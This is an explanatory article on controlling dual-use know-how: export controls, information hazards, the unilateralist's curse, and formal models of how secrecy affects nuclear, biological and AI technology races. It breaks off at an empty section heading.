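# Arms races and the controlled sharing of dual-use know-how

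## What counts as dual-use know-how, and how can it be restricted?

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military, or otherwise harmful, uses. Uranium enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and research on how a virus passes between animals can also be useful to a maker of biological weapons. Since the 1940s governments have restricted the materials and machines behind such technologies and, in some cases, the know-how, which is the knowledge needed to make or use the technology. They do this partly to prevent proliferation (the spread to new holders of a weapon or the means to make it) and partly to stay ahead of rivals. Supporters expect restriction to make misuse and war less likely, while critics say it speeds up arms races and drives those excluded to develop the technology themselves. American officials and scientists debated this before the first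 nuclear test in 1945, and the debate resumed in 2026 over the licensing of AI models.

Legal definitions of dual use are broad. The European Union's definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, covers any item, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Read literally, that includes much of ordinary industry. Much of the disagreement is about which uses are bad. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) note in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* that the line is sometimes drawn between peaceful and military uses and sometimes between one military user and another. For example, satellite images help to verify arms treaties and also to aim weapons, and a government may want its own forces to use them for aiming but fear an adversary doing the same.

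Writers define dual-use technology differently. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, found that some mean military technology that later finds civilian uses, some mean civilian technology that armies adopt, and others, including US regulators, mean anything that can be used in either setting. A technology's origin affects who has to cooperate in controlling it. Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, notes that nuclear technology began inside government weapons programmes, whereas biology and computing were mainly civilian, and most of the people who now work with them are in universities and companies.

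### Materials, equipment and two kinds of knowledge

A control can target materials, equipment, written knowledge or tacit knowledge. Carbon fibre, which manufacturers use in both sporting goods and missile structures, shows how these can be controlled separately. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), which a group of exporting states agreed on for use in their national laws, has one entry for the fibre and another for machines that wind it into shape by coordinating their winding motions along three or more axes. Certain composites are controlled only if their fibres exceed set values for stiffness and strength relative to weight. Semi-finished parts designed solely for sports equipment or cars are exempt.

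The same list defines "technology" as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. This information takes the form of technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, which covers instruction, skills, training and "working knowledge". Technical assistance therefore includes much of what scholars call tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from other people and that written instructions do not convey.

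The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, summarised it as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it in the 1930s, yet only people who had already built a cyclotron managed to build one elsewhere. The physicist Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate before attempting one in Washington. Dennis also cites the Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952 as a second centre for weapons design. Its staff had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, where the first bombs were made, but their first two tests failed. This example is weaker than the first, because the Livermore designers were deliberately trying new designs and unfamiliar materials and might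 have failed anyway.

Scholars disagree about how much protection the need for skill gives. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a later attempt would have to reinvent them rather than copy them. Dennis makes the weaker claim that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably not stop, but will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The need for skill can also decline over time. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does the job.

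Basic know-how, meaning the general principles and methods behind a technology rather than the design of one product, is harder to control than any object. Inspectors can count the centrifuges a country has left after it ships one abroad, but a country that explains how centrifuges work still has that knowledge, the listener can easily copy it, and nobody can take it back. In biology, a single well-meaning scientist is enough to "irretrievably release" a dangerous technique, according to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. Basic know-how also underlies many applications. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of research into how a common drug works, which could help someone alter a pathogen so that the drug no longer stops it. A rule strict enough to suppress that finding would also suppress a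 lot of useful medical research.

Evans concludes that the spread of intangible transfers, such as files and conversations, puts in doubt the assumption behind all export control, that a supplier can exclude others from a technology. That seems right for software, where Gallagher and colleagues also expect attempts at denial to fail. But the conclusion is too strong for technologies that require something scarce besides knowledge. Lewis and colleagues observe that even with perfect knowledge, only a state or something like one can build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Harris accordingly ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, followed by biology and then information technology.

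Most export controls do not cover basic knowledge. The Wassenaar list exempts basic scientific research and anything in the public domain, and the US government has held since 1985 that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Restricting basic know-how therefore usually requires another instrument or a decision by the scientists themselves.

### From secrecy to publication

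Controlled dissemination, which falls between full secrecy and open publication, means sharing know-how only with approved recipients and on stated conditions. An approved state, firm or laboratory is a licensed partner. The instruments below are listed roughly from most closed to most open.

| Instrument | How it works |
|---|---|
| Classification | The state forbids disclosure to anyone without clearance. |
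| Export licence | An exporter must get its government's permission for a transfer abroad. |
| Deemed-export rule | An institution needs a similar licence before it shows controlled technology to a foreign national at home. |
| Supplier group | States that can supply a technology agree on what to control, and each applies the agreement through its own licences. |
| Conditional access | The holder shares know-how with partners that accept limits on its use and, often, inspection. |
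| Review before publication | A journal, sponsor or agency checks a text for dangerous detail before it appears. |
| Open publication | Anyone may read the work, and nobody needs permission. |

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an extreme case of classification. It made all information about how to build nuclear weapons secret automatically, whatever its source, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided to release it. The act shut out even Britain and Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb. In 1954 Congress amended it to allow conditional access. American officials could now share some nuclear information with foreigners who wanted to build commercial reactors, as long as the recipient country accepted rules on end use and safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

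An export licence depends on what the applicant declares. In the European Union, an exporter must tell the authorities who will use the item, where and for what, and must keep records for five years. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end-user and lasts up to two years. The EU also has general authorisations for a short list of trusted destinations, including Japan and the United States, so exporters do not have to apply separately each time.

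Licences for goods are enforced at the border, but know-how can reach foreign nationals without crossing one. The United States addresses this through its "deemed export" rule. *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt, as BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains. According to *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, a release can be a look at a plan, a conversation or hands-on training with controlled equipment. A professor who trains a visiting researcher on such equipment may therefore need a licence, which makes the rule one of the few instruments aimed directly at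 tacit knowledge.

Universities can work under the rule because it has a large exemption. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts results from the export regulations if researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. The exemption still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own proprietary information or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. If the researchers or their institution decide to keep a result restricted, however, the exemption ends and the result may require a licence. Oddly, scientists who withhold a worrying result from publication and share it with a few trusted colleagues abroad may therefore need a licence, though they would not need one to publish it openly.

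Review before publication happens mostly in biology. Harris gives the journals of the American Society for Microbiology as an example and finds no equivalent in nuclear research or computing.

Supplier groups exist because refusing a licence in one country achieves little if a firm in another will sell the same thing. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists four main groups: the Nuclear Suppliers Group; the Missile Technology Control Regime; the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Their members decide by consensus, and SIPRI describes their agreements as politically rather than legally binding. Wassenaar has 42 member states, each of which can block a newcomer, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*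 (2026).

### Races and the security dilemma

People use "arms race" for two different contests. In one, rivals stockpile weapons they already know how to make, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear warheads for much of the Cold War. The other is a technology race, in which rivals compete to be first to develop a new capability; EA Forum's *Technology race* notes that writers often call this an arms race too. Control of know-how matters far more in a technology race, because a state that is behind may lack precisely what the leader knows. A state that is behind in stockpiling mostly lacks money, factories or material, which a rival's secrets would do little to supply.

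*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) formally models a danger created by technology races themselves. Each state in the model must trade the safety of the new technology against its own performance in the race, and an accident harms every state, including those that took care. A state can also race without a competitor. The United States built the atomic bomb believing that Germany was doing the same, but Dennis writes that Germany had decided against a comparable project in about October 1941.

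The security dilemma underlies both contests. A state that arms only to protect itself cannot prove this to its neighbours, so they feel less safe and arm in turn. All of them end up spending more without becoming safer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the Cold War build-up along these lines, saying that both superpowers kept building because they feared falling behind, though neither wanted the danger this created. Dual-use technology makes the problem worse because an enrichment plant looks much the same from outside whether its owner wants electricity or bombs.

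### Four approaches to control

Gallagher and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, divide the history of American policy into four approaches. In unilateral access denial, one country tries alone to keep a technology from everyone else. Examples include the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and sabotage such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's enrichment centrifuges. In the "allies versus adversaries" approach, friendly states share technology with one another and refuse it to the opposing bloc. The Western powers set up CoCom in 1949 to do this, and the Wassenaar Arrangement later grew out of it. Such a coalition becomes hard to maintain once the allies can make the technology themselves and begin to worry about losing sales.

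In the "suppliers against seekers" approach, states that have a technology, including rivals, agree to withhold it from states that don't, even their own allies. The United States and the Soviet Union joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group on these terms in the 1970s. Gallagher and colleagues think this approach can work for a while if the suppliers stay united, but that it causes resentment among the countries left out.

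All three are forms of supply-side control, which denies access to technology without reducing demand for it. The fourth approach, cooperative management, aims to reduce demand. States agree to rules on how technology is used rather than who can have it, and to inspections that verify compliance, so that each country has less reason to want the weapon. The main example is the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, accepted inspections and were promised help with civilian nuclear power. Getting so many states to agree is slow, and verifying compliance and responding to cheating are even harder.

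A government can combine these approaches, and the United States usually has, but a policy of allies versus adversaries conflicts with a suppliers' agreement. The policy gives allies technology that the agreement might deny them, and it treats as an enemy a state whose cooperation the suppliers need. Gallagher and colleagues consider it counterproductive to pursue both at once. The recent record of the Wassenaar Arrangement partly supports their view. As the war in Ukraine strained relations, Russia, which is a member, vetoed several additions to the control list. SIPRI reports that by 2025 a growing number of states, and the EU, had put controls on those items without waiting for the group.

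## How is withholding knowledge supposed to reduce risk?

Governments restrict know-how alone, with their allies or in agreement with rival suppliers, but the case for doing so is much the same each time. It has four premises:

1. The fewer states, firms or people hold dangerous knowledge, the fewer chances there are of misuse or an accident.
2. Nobody can undo publication, whereas a holder who keeps knowledge back can still release it later.
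3. A holder who shares knowledge privately can attach conditions.
4. Delay gives other people time to prepare defences and write rules.

If all four are true of a technology, secrecy or controlled sharing looks safer than open publication. The usual reply is that publication also helps people defend against misuse.

### More holders, more chances

Suppose n holders each have the same probability p of causing a disaster in any one year, and nothing one holder does affects the others. The chance that a single holder gets through the year safely is 1 − p. The chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

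1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder poses a 1% risk a year, five holders produce a total risk of 4.9% a year and 50 produce 39.5%. Openness might also make each holder safer, for example by letting them learn from one another's mistakes. But for 50 holders to be as safe in total as five, openness would have to cut each holder's risk to about 0.1% a year. As a rule of thumb, if the number of holders rises tenfold, each holder's risk must fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the total the same.

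The formula also works over several years, since five holders have as many chances to cause a disaster in ten years as 50 have in one. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied it to technologies that could end civilisation and found that the median time to the first disaster is roughly 0.7/(n × p) years. With p at 1%, the median is 14 years for five holders and under a year and a half for 50. In this model, limiting the number of holders only postpones the disaster, and preventing it requires a lower p.

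Sotos also estimated how large n could become in biology by counting the people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. There were about 180,000, which Sotos took as a rough count of those who might be able to exploit a dangerous technique in future. With that many holders, the median would reach a century only if each holder's yearly chance of causing the disaster were below about one in 26 million. The count is probably far too high for any weapon that exists now. Harris writes that making a weapons-grade biological agent and spreading it effectively is much harder than people generally believe.

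Counting the holders is usually easier than estimating p. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) estimated p from a US government report that listed four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory staff in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work. That makes p 0.2% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance that at least one infected worker carries a pathogen outside is then 18%. It rises to 91% if p is 2.4%, a figure they derived from an official risk assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas. They put the chance that such an escape would start a pandemic at between 1% and 30%.

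Klotz (2015) repeated the calculation for 30 laboratories and got 45% with the US government data. The same formula gave 0.03% with an estimate of p by Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose own experiments were part of the dispute. The results differ by a factor of 1,500, so the model cannot settle an argument between people who disagree this much about p.

Some people doubt that wider access has made the world more dangerous. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, responds to warnings that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers. Its author had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. That complaint is fair, but for very rare disasters, a short record would look much the same whether or not the danger was growing.

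### Leaks, rediscovery and unequal holders

The model assumes that a secret stays secret. Suppose instead that each of five holders has a 5% chance per year of leaking the knowledge to everyone. Leaks follow the same formula as disasters, so the secret has only a 28% chance of lasting five years. With 20 holders, the chance is below 1%. Each licensed partner a government adds therefore makes a leak more likely, even if every partner uses the technology carefully. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), suggests that leaks may also speed up as a leader pulls ahead, so a country might be able to keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level.

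Outsiders may also work out the knowledge for themselves. If 20 of the 45 excluded parties do so, there are 25 holders and the yearly risk is 22.2%, still well below the 39.5% under full openness. But people who work it out alone may handle it less safely than people who learned from a careful predecessor. Lewis and colleagues note that withholding knowledge makes accidents by well-intentioned people more likely. If p is 2% for the 20 who rediscovered the technology, the total risk rises to 36.5%, only 3 percentage points below full openness.

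Some holders are also more dangerous than others. Suppose 49 of them have a p of only 0.1% and one has a p of 20%. The total risk is about 24%. Excluding the one dangerous holder brings it below 5%, while excluding any of the others makes almost no difference. Sotos describes the extreme case, in which someone acquires the technology in order to use it and the number of other holders stops mattering. These differences between holders favour controlled dissemination over general secrecy, as long as whoever chooses the partners can recognise the dangerous one. That is probably easier with a few dozen states than with thousands of individuals.

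The few who hold a weapon may themselves be the threat. The only use of nuclear weapons in war came in 1945, when a single country had them. A holder that fears no retaliation may be more willing to use a weapon, in which case p falls as n rises. One case at the end of a world war cannot establish this, and the argument does not extend to accidents or to terrorists who are indifferent to retaliation. Still, it gives everyone else a reason to doubt that the holders' secrecy protects them.

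A monopoly can also provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports keeping dangerous AI systems from terrorists but warns against letting one state get far ahead, because rivals might strike before they fell permanently behind. It notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

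Some people with access to secrets also benefit from keeping them. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders access to classified information is "the chief source of their power". This gives them a motive to overstate the danger of publication, and outsiders cannot check their claims.

### Information hazards

Much of the later debate uses Bostrom's term "information hazard", which means a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, because a capable developer can work out the details. News that something can be done, called a feasibility signal, helps rivals even without revealing a method. Governments can classify a blueprint,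 but this news is harder to withhold because they can hardly hide a nuclear explosion.

Information that is already public can also be hazardous. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a published danger that others had overlooked. Lewis and colleagues report that when the Geneva Protocol of 1925 renounced biological weapons, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and began developing its own. They also write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. To avoid drawing this kind of attention, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* omits the citations for one of its paragraphs, since citing dangerous details would make them easier to find.

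A clumsy attempt at secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Once people are arguing in public about whether to suppress a result, suppressing it may do more harm than leaving it alone.

Bostrom also distinguishes an enemy hazard, in which information strengthens a particular adversary, from a development hazard, in which new capabilities are dangerous no matter who has them. Sharing know-how only with allies guards against an enemy hazard but does little about a development hazard, since an allied laboratory can also have an accident.

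Published knowledge cannot be taken back, so a holder who is unsure about publishing can keep both options open by waiting. That is a good reason to pause when the danger is large and unclear. It is a weaker reason for permanent secrecy, which also keeps the knowledge from people who could use it to prevent harm. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist, because the benefits of the information may far outweigh the harm.

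### The unilateralist's curse

When several people hold the same secret, any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this leads to too much publication even if everyone means well.

In their model, each of N people wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. The action's true value is V, but each person estimates it as V plus their own random error. If V is negative, each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it positive, and the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for disasters. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is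 selfish or biased, but the action happens whenever the most optimistic person judges it worthwhile.

Bostrom and colleagues' main historical example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep this secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether publication did more harm than good.

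As a remedy, "The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so. The group can discuss the decision, hold a vote or follow an existing rule. People who cannot communicate can each require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the estimate should exceed 0.54 standard deviations with two people and one standard deviation with four.

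One objection is that many valuable acts were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote in Ellsberg's case might have included outsiders. The second reply weakens their case, because the result then depends on who is counted. The effect is also smaller when errors are not independent. Scientists who have read the same papers and talked to one another will tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them raises the risk by less than the formula implies.

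Even where the curse is strong, it is a reason to decide as a group, and the group may well decide to publish. The curse can also work in reverse when every member must agree before anything happens, because the most pessimistic member then decides and too little gets done. Bostrom and colleagues apply this to vetoes in the UN Security Council. It also applies to a supplier group that needs consensus to change its control list, though a member that vetoes a change may be pursuing its own interests rather than misjudging the common good.

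### Attaching conditions

Someone who shares knowledge privately can choose who receives it and set terms, which publication does not allow. How well those terms reduce risk depends on enforcement. According to Harris, international inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons, but nobody does the same for biology or information technology. Nuclear terms are also easier to enforce because fewer than ten countries supply reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. A supplier of fuel or parts can stop deliveries if a partner breaks the terms, but a supplier of knowledge alone has nothing left to withhold.

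In *Intangible Threats*, Montiel (2025) proposes that members of the Missile Technology Control Regime require missile experts who travel to certain countries to get an export licence for any knowledge they plan to share there. Montiel argues that this would preserve academic freedom. A Norwegian case described in Håvard Markussen's *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) suggests otherwise. A district court sentenced a professor to eight months in prison for letting four Iranian doctoral candidates, without a licence, use a scanning electron microscope, an instrument that firms have sold since the 1960s. A higher court acquitted the professor because the work was basic research and the knowledge was already public, but the case had lasted four years and ended the professor's academic career.

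Norwegian universities remained cautious after the acquittal, even though the courts had eventually applied the law's exemptions and one could blame the prosecutors rather than the rule. One research centre, NORCE, stopped all hiring from Iran, China, Russia and some other countries. Institutions that risk prosecution for sharing too much, but face no penalty for sharing too little, are likely to refuse far more than the law requires.

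### Attackers and defenders

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes the simplest case for delay, arguing that society's ability to limit harm from a dangerous AI capability depends on how much time passes between a laboratory telling the government about it and malicious users getting hold of it. That time helps only if people use it to prepare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists possible preparations, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to cyberattacks, but describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Secrecy can also hinder preparation, because defenders may need the knowledge being withheld.

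Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out when publication helps defenders more than attackers. They were responding to AI researchers who defended open publication with arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

How much withholding knowledge hinders attackers depends on whether they could use it and whether they would have got it anyway. A first-rate state laboratory may discover it unaided, and an incompetent group can do nothing with it. Publication makes the most difference to those in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. The form of publication also matters, since a scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups while working code helps people with little skill. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about biology. Sharing an easily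 discovered fact does little harm if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, but it may do more if they are numerous and unskilled, because many of them might not have discovered it on their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. They exclude the argument, which scientists often make, that a result is safe to publish because somebody else soon will. Their advice is sensible for a profession that can set common rules, but less useful to a single government, because foreign laboratories may publish regardless of what it decides.

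Publication helps defenders if they did not already have the knowledge, if enough of them can work on the problem, if a solution exists and if they can spread it cheaply. Software flaws often meet all these conditions. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so silence offers little protection. Researchers commonly warn the software's maker first and publish later, which is a brief form of controlled dissemination.

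Scientists have tried for decades to make an HIV vaccine without success, so publishing how to make a pathogen of that kind would help attackers without giving defenders a solution. Nuclear technology is an even clearer case, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. But the effect of publication doesn't depend simply on whether the subject is computing or biology. If doctors can develop a treatment for a disease reasonably quickly, publication may help them more than it helps an attacker. Conversely, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building by hand.

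Software can be slow to fix as well. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that power grids and water systems may run unpatched software for years or decades, because operators cannot interrupt service or the developer has gone out of business. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that AI may help attackers find more flaws and exploit them sooner, and recommends getting advanced AI tools to defenders first.

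These differences affect the result of the n-holder calculation. Once nearly everyone has installed the patch, publishing a software flaw may cut the risk from each holder more than tenfold, which would make the total risk lower than under secrecy even with 50 holders. By contrast, if nobody can treat a virus, publishing its recipe adds holders without lowering p.

For AI, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their reason is that AI often exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Their framework considers only deliberate misuse, leaving out military instability and the wider benefits of open science, so keeping a result secret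 could pass their test and still worsen a race between states.

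## Does secrecy slow a race or speed it up?

A laboratory that works in secret hides both its methods and its progress. A rival that learns the methods gains a new ability. If it learns only about the progress, it gains no new ability but may work faster or take fewer precautions. Keeping methods secret probably slows a race and leaves the leader further ahead. Keeping progress secret can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending mainly on how much a small lead matters and on whether the rivals are trying to hold each other to a slower pace.

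The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. A paper that explains a method also shows that its authors have it. Silence can be informative too, as it was for Soviet physicists when their Western colleagues stopped publishing on fission.

### Sharing methods

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered what would happen if AI developers released their source code and published their algorithms and insights as soon as they could. Copying software costs almost nothing, so in the short run current techniques would spread faster. In the long run, firms would earn less from ideas they could not keep to themselves and might spend less on research, but laboratories would also stop duplicating one another's work and negotiating over patents. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger if a law or professional norm made every developer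 more open. If one laboratory chose to open up, its rivals would keep most of their reasons to invest, and progress would plausibly speed up.

Bostrom gave more weight to the gap between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. A leader with a narrow margin cannot pause without losing its lead. Suppose a system needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A team that is a year ahead can do the work and still be first, but a team that is two months ahead must skip it or lose the race. The same is true of any precaution that makes the system slower or less capable. A larger group of near-leaders is also more likely to include at least one that goes ahead without safeguards.

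Bostrom favoured publishing safety techniques and letting outsiders examine a project's goals and plans. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. The case against sharing other methods depends on the leader using its lead to take precautions, since a longer lead does not improve safety if the leader is careless. Sharing methods does not always close the gap either, because a competitor with the right algorithm but too few computers is still behind.

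### Knowing where rivals stand

Most formal work on races concerns the other kind of information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its technology then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

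A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. As µ rises, capability does more to determine the winner and teams can gain less by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

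| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

To see why knowledge can be dangerous, suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety level and e is the degree of enmity. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader must keep its safety level no higher than Δ/e to stay ahead. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and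 runs an 80% risk of disaster. Bostrom worries about shared methods for the same reason, since anything that narrows Δ also lowers the leader's safety level.

If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, because strong teams expect to win even with precautions. The winner is therefore dangerous only if every team is weak. When µ is high, this happens less often than two teams being close in capability.

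No government could achieve the zeros in the table through secrecy, because the teams in that column do not know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was in roughly that state, as nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. A decision about secrecy is a choice between the last two columns, where the advantage of secrecy is modest and reverses in the bottom row, where enmity and µ are both low.

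Reducing enmity lowers the risk more than hiding capabilities does. With two teams and µ at 2, hiding capabilities cuts the risk from 42% to 33%, whereas halving enmity while everything stays public cuts it to 23%. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) worked out one way to reduce enmity, in which firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If full rivals valued those causes as highly as their own success, a promise to give away half the prize would halve their effective enmity. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a firm that won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

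### When a small lead decides the race

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Research usually involves more luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore generalised the model for two states so that the one behind sometimes wins. A state's performance k is its capability x minus its safety effort s:

k = x − s

The chance that state i beats state j is:

e^(m × k_i) / (e^(m × k_i) + e^(m × k_j))

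Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. A side with a 0.2 lead in performance wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. In the limit of infinite m, the leader always wins, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues had studied.

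More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety raises the chance of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than private information when decisiveness (m) was below 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

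Learning a rival's capability can have two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. States that discover they are close abandon precautions. When m is high, the second effect outweighs the first. As m falls, states that know they are level soon restore their precautions, because cutting corners no longer gains them much. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability has less reason to do so, because it still assumes it is probably behind and keeps taking risks to catch up.

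Even in a decisive race, which the leader always wins, the risk can be nearly the same with public and private information. With µ and enmity at the values in that example, the formulas give a risk of 49.5% in both cases. The top row of the table shows a 9-point difference because µ is higher there.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a project, when nobody knows which efforts will pay off. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that American officials could forecast how long the work would take. Decisiveness is also likely to be high when a new technology only improves on an old one. This suggests that states should be open about their progress early on and more discreet near the end.

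That advice is hard to follow because nobody can measure m during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues inferred it from how confident scientists and officials sounded, which measures belief. But belief may be what matters. They warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can lead states to take more risks even when the claims are false.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give fit their model only loosely. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the build-up. They may be right, but most of the build-up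 was stockpiling rather than a technology race.

The Soviet Union demonstrated its abilities in space by launching Sputnik in October 1957. The United States, which had not been hurrying, launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret, built six bombs between 1979 and 1990 and provoked no race. But hardly any of its neighbours could have built a bomb, and the superpowers already had thousands, so there might have been no race even if the programme had been public.

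Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance through its own failed tests. In these races both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while part of the benefit depends on what the other does. A leader that keeps its work secret may be safe from being overtaken but still be harmed by an accident in a laboratory it knows nothing about.

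### Warnings that reveal a lead

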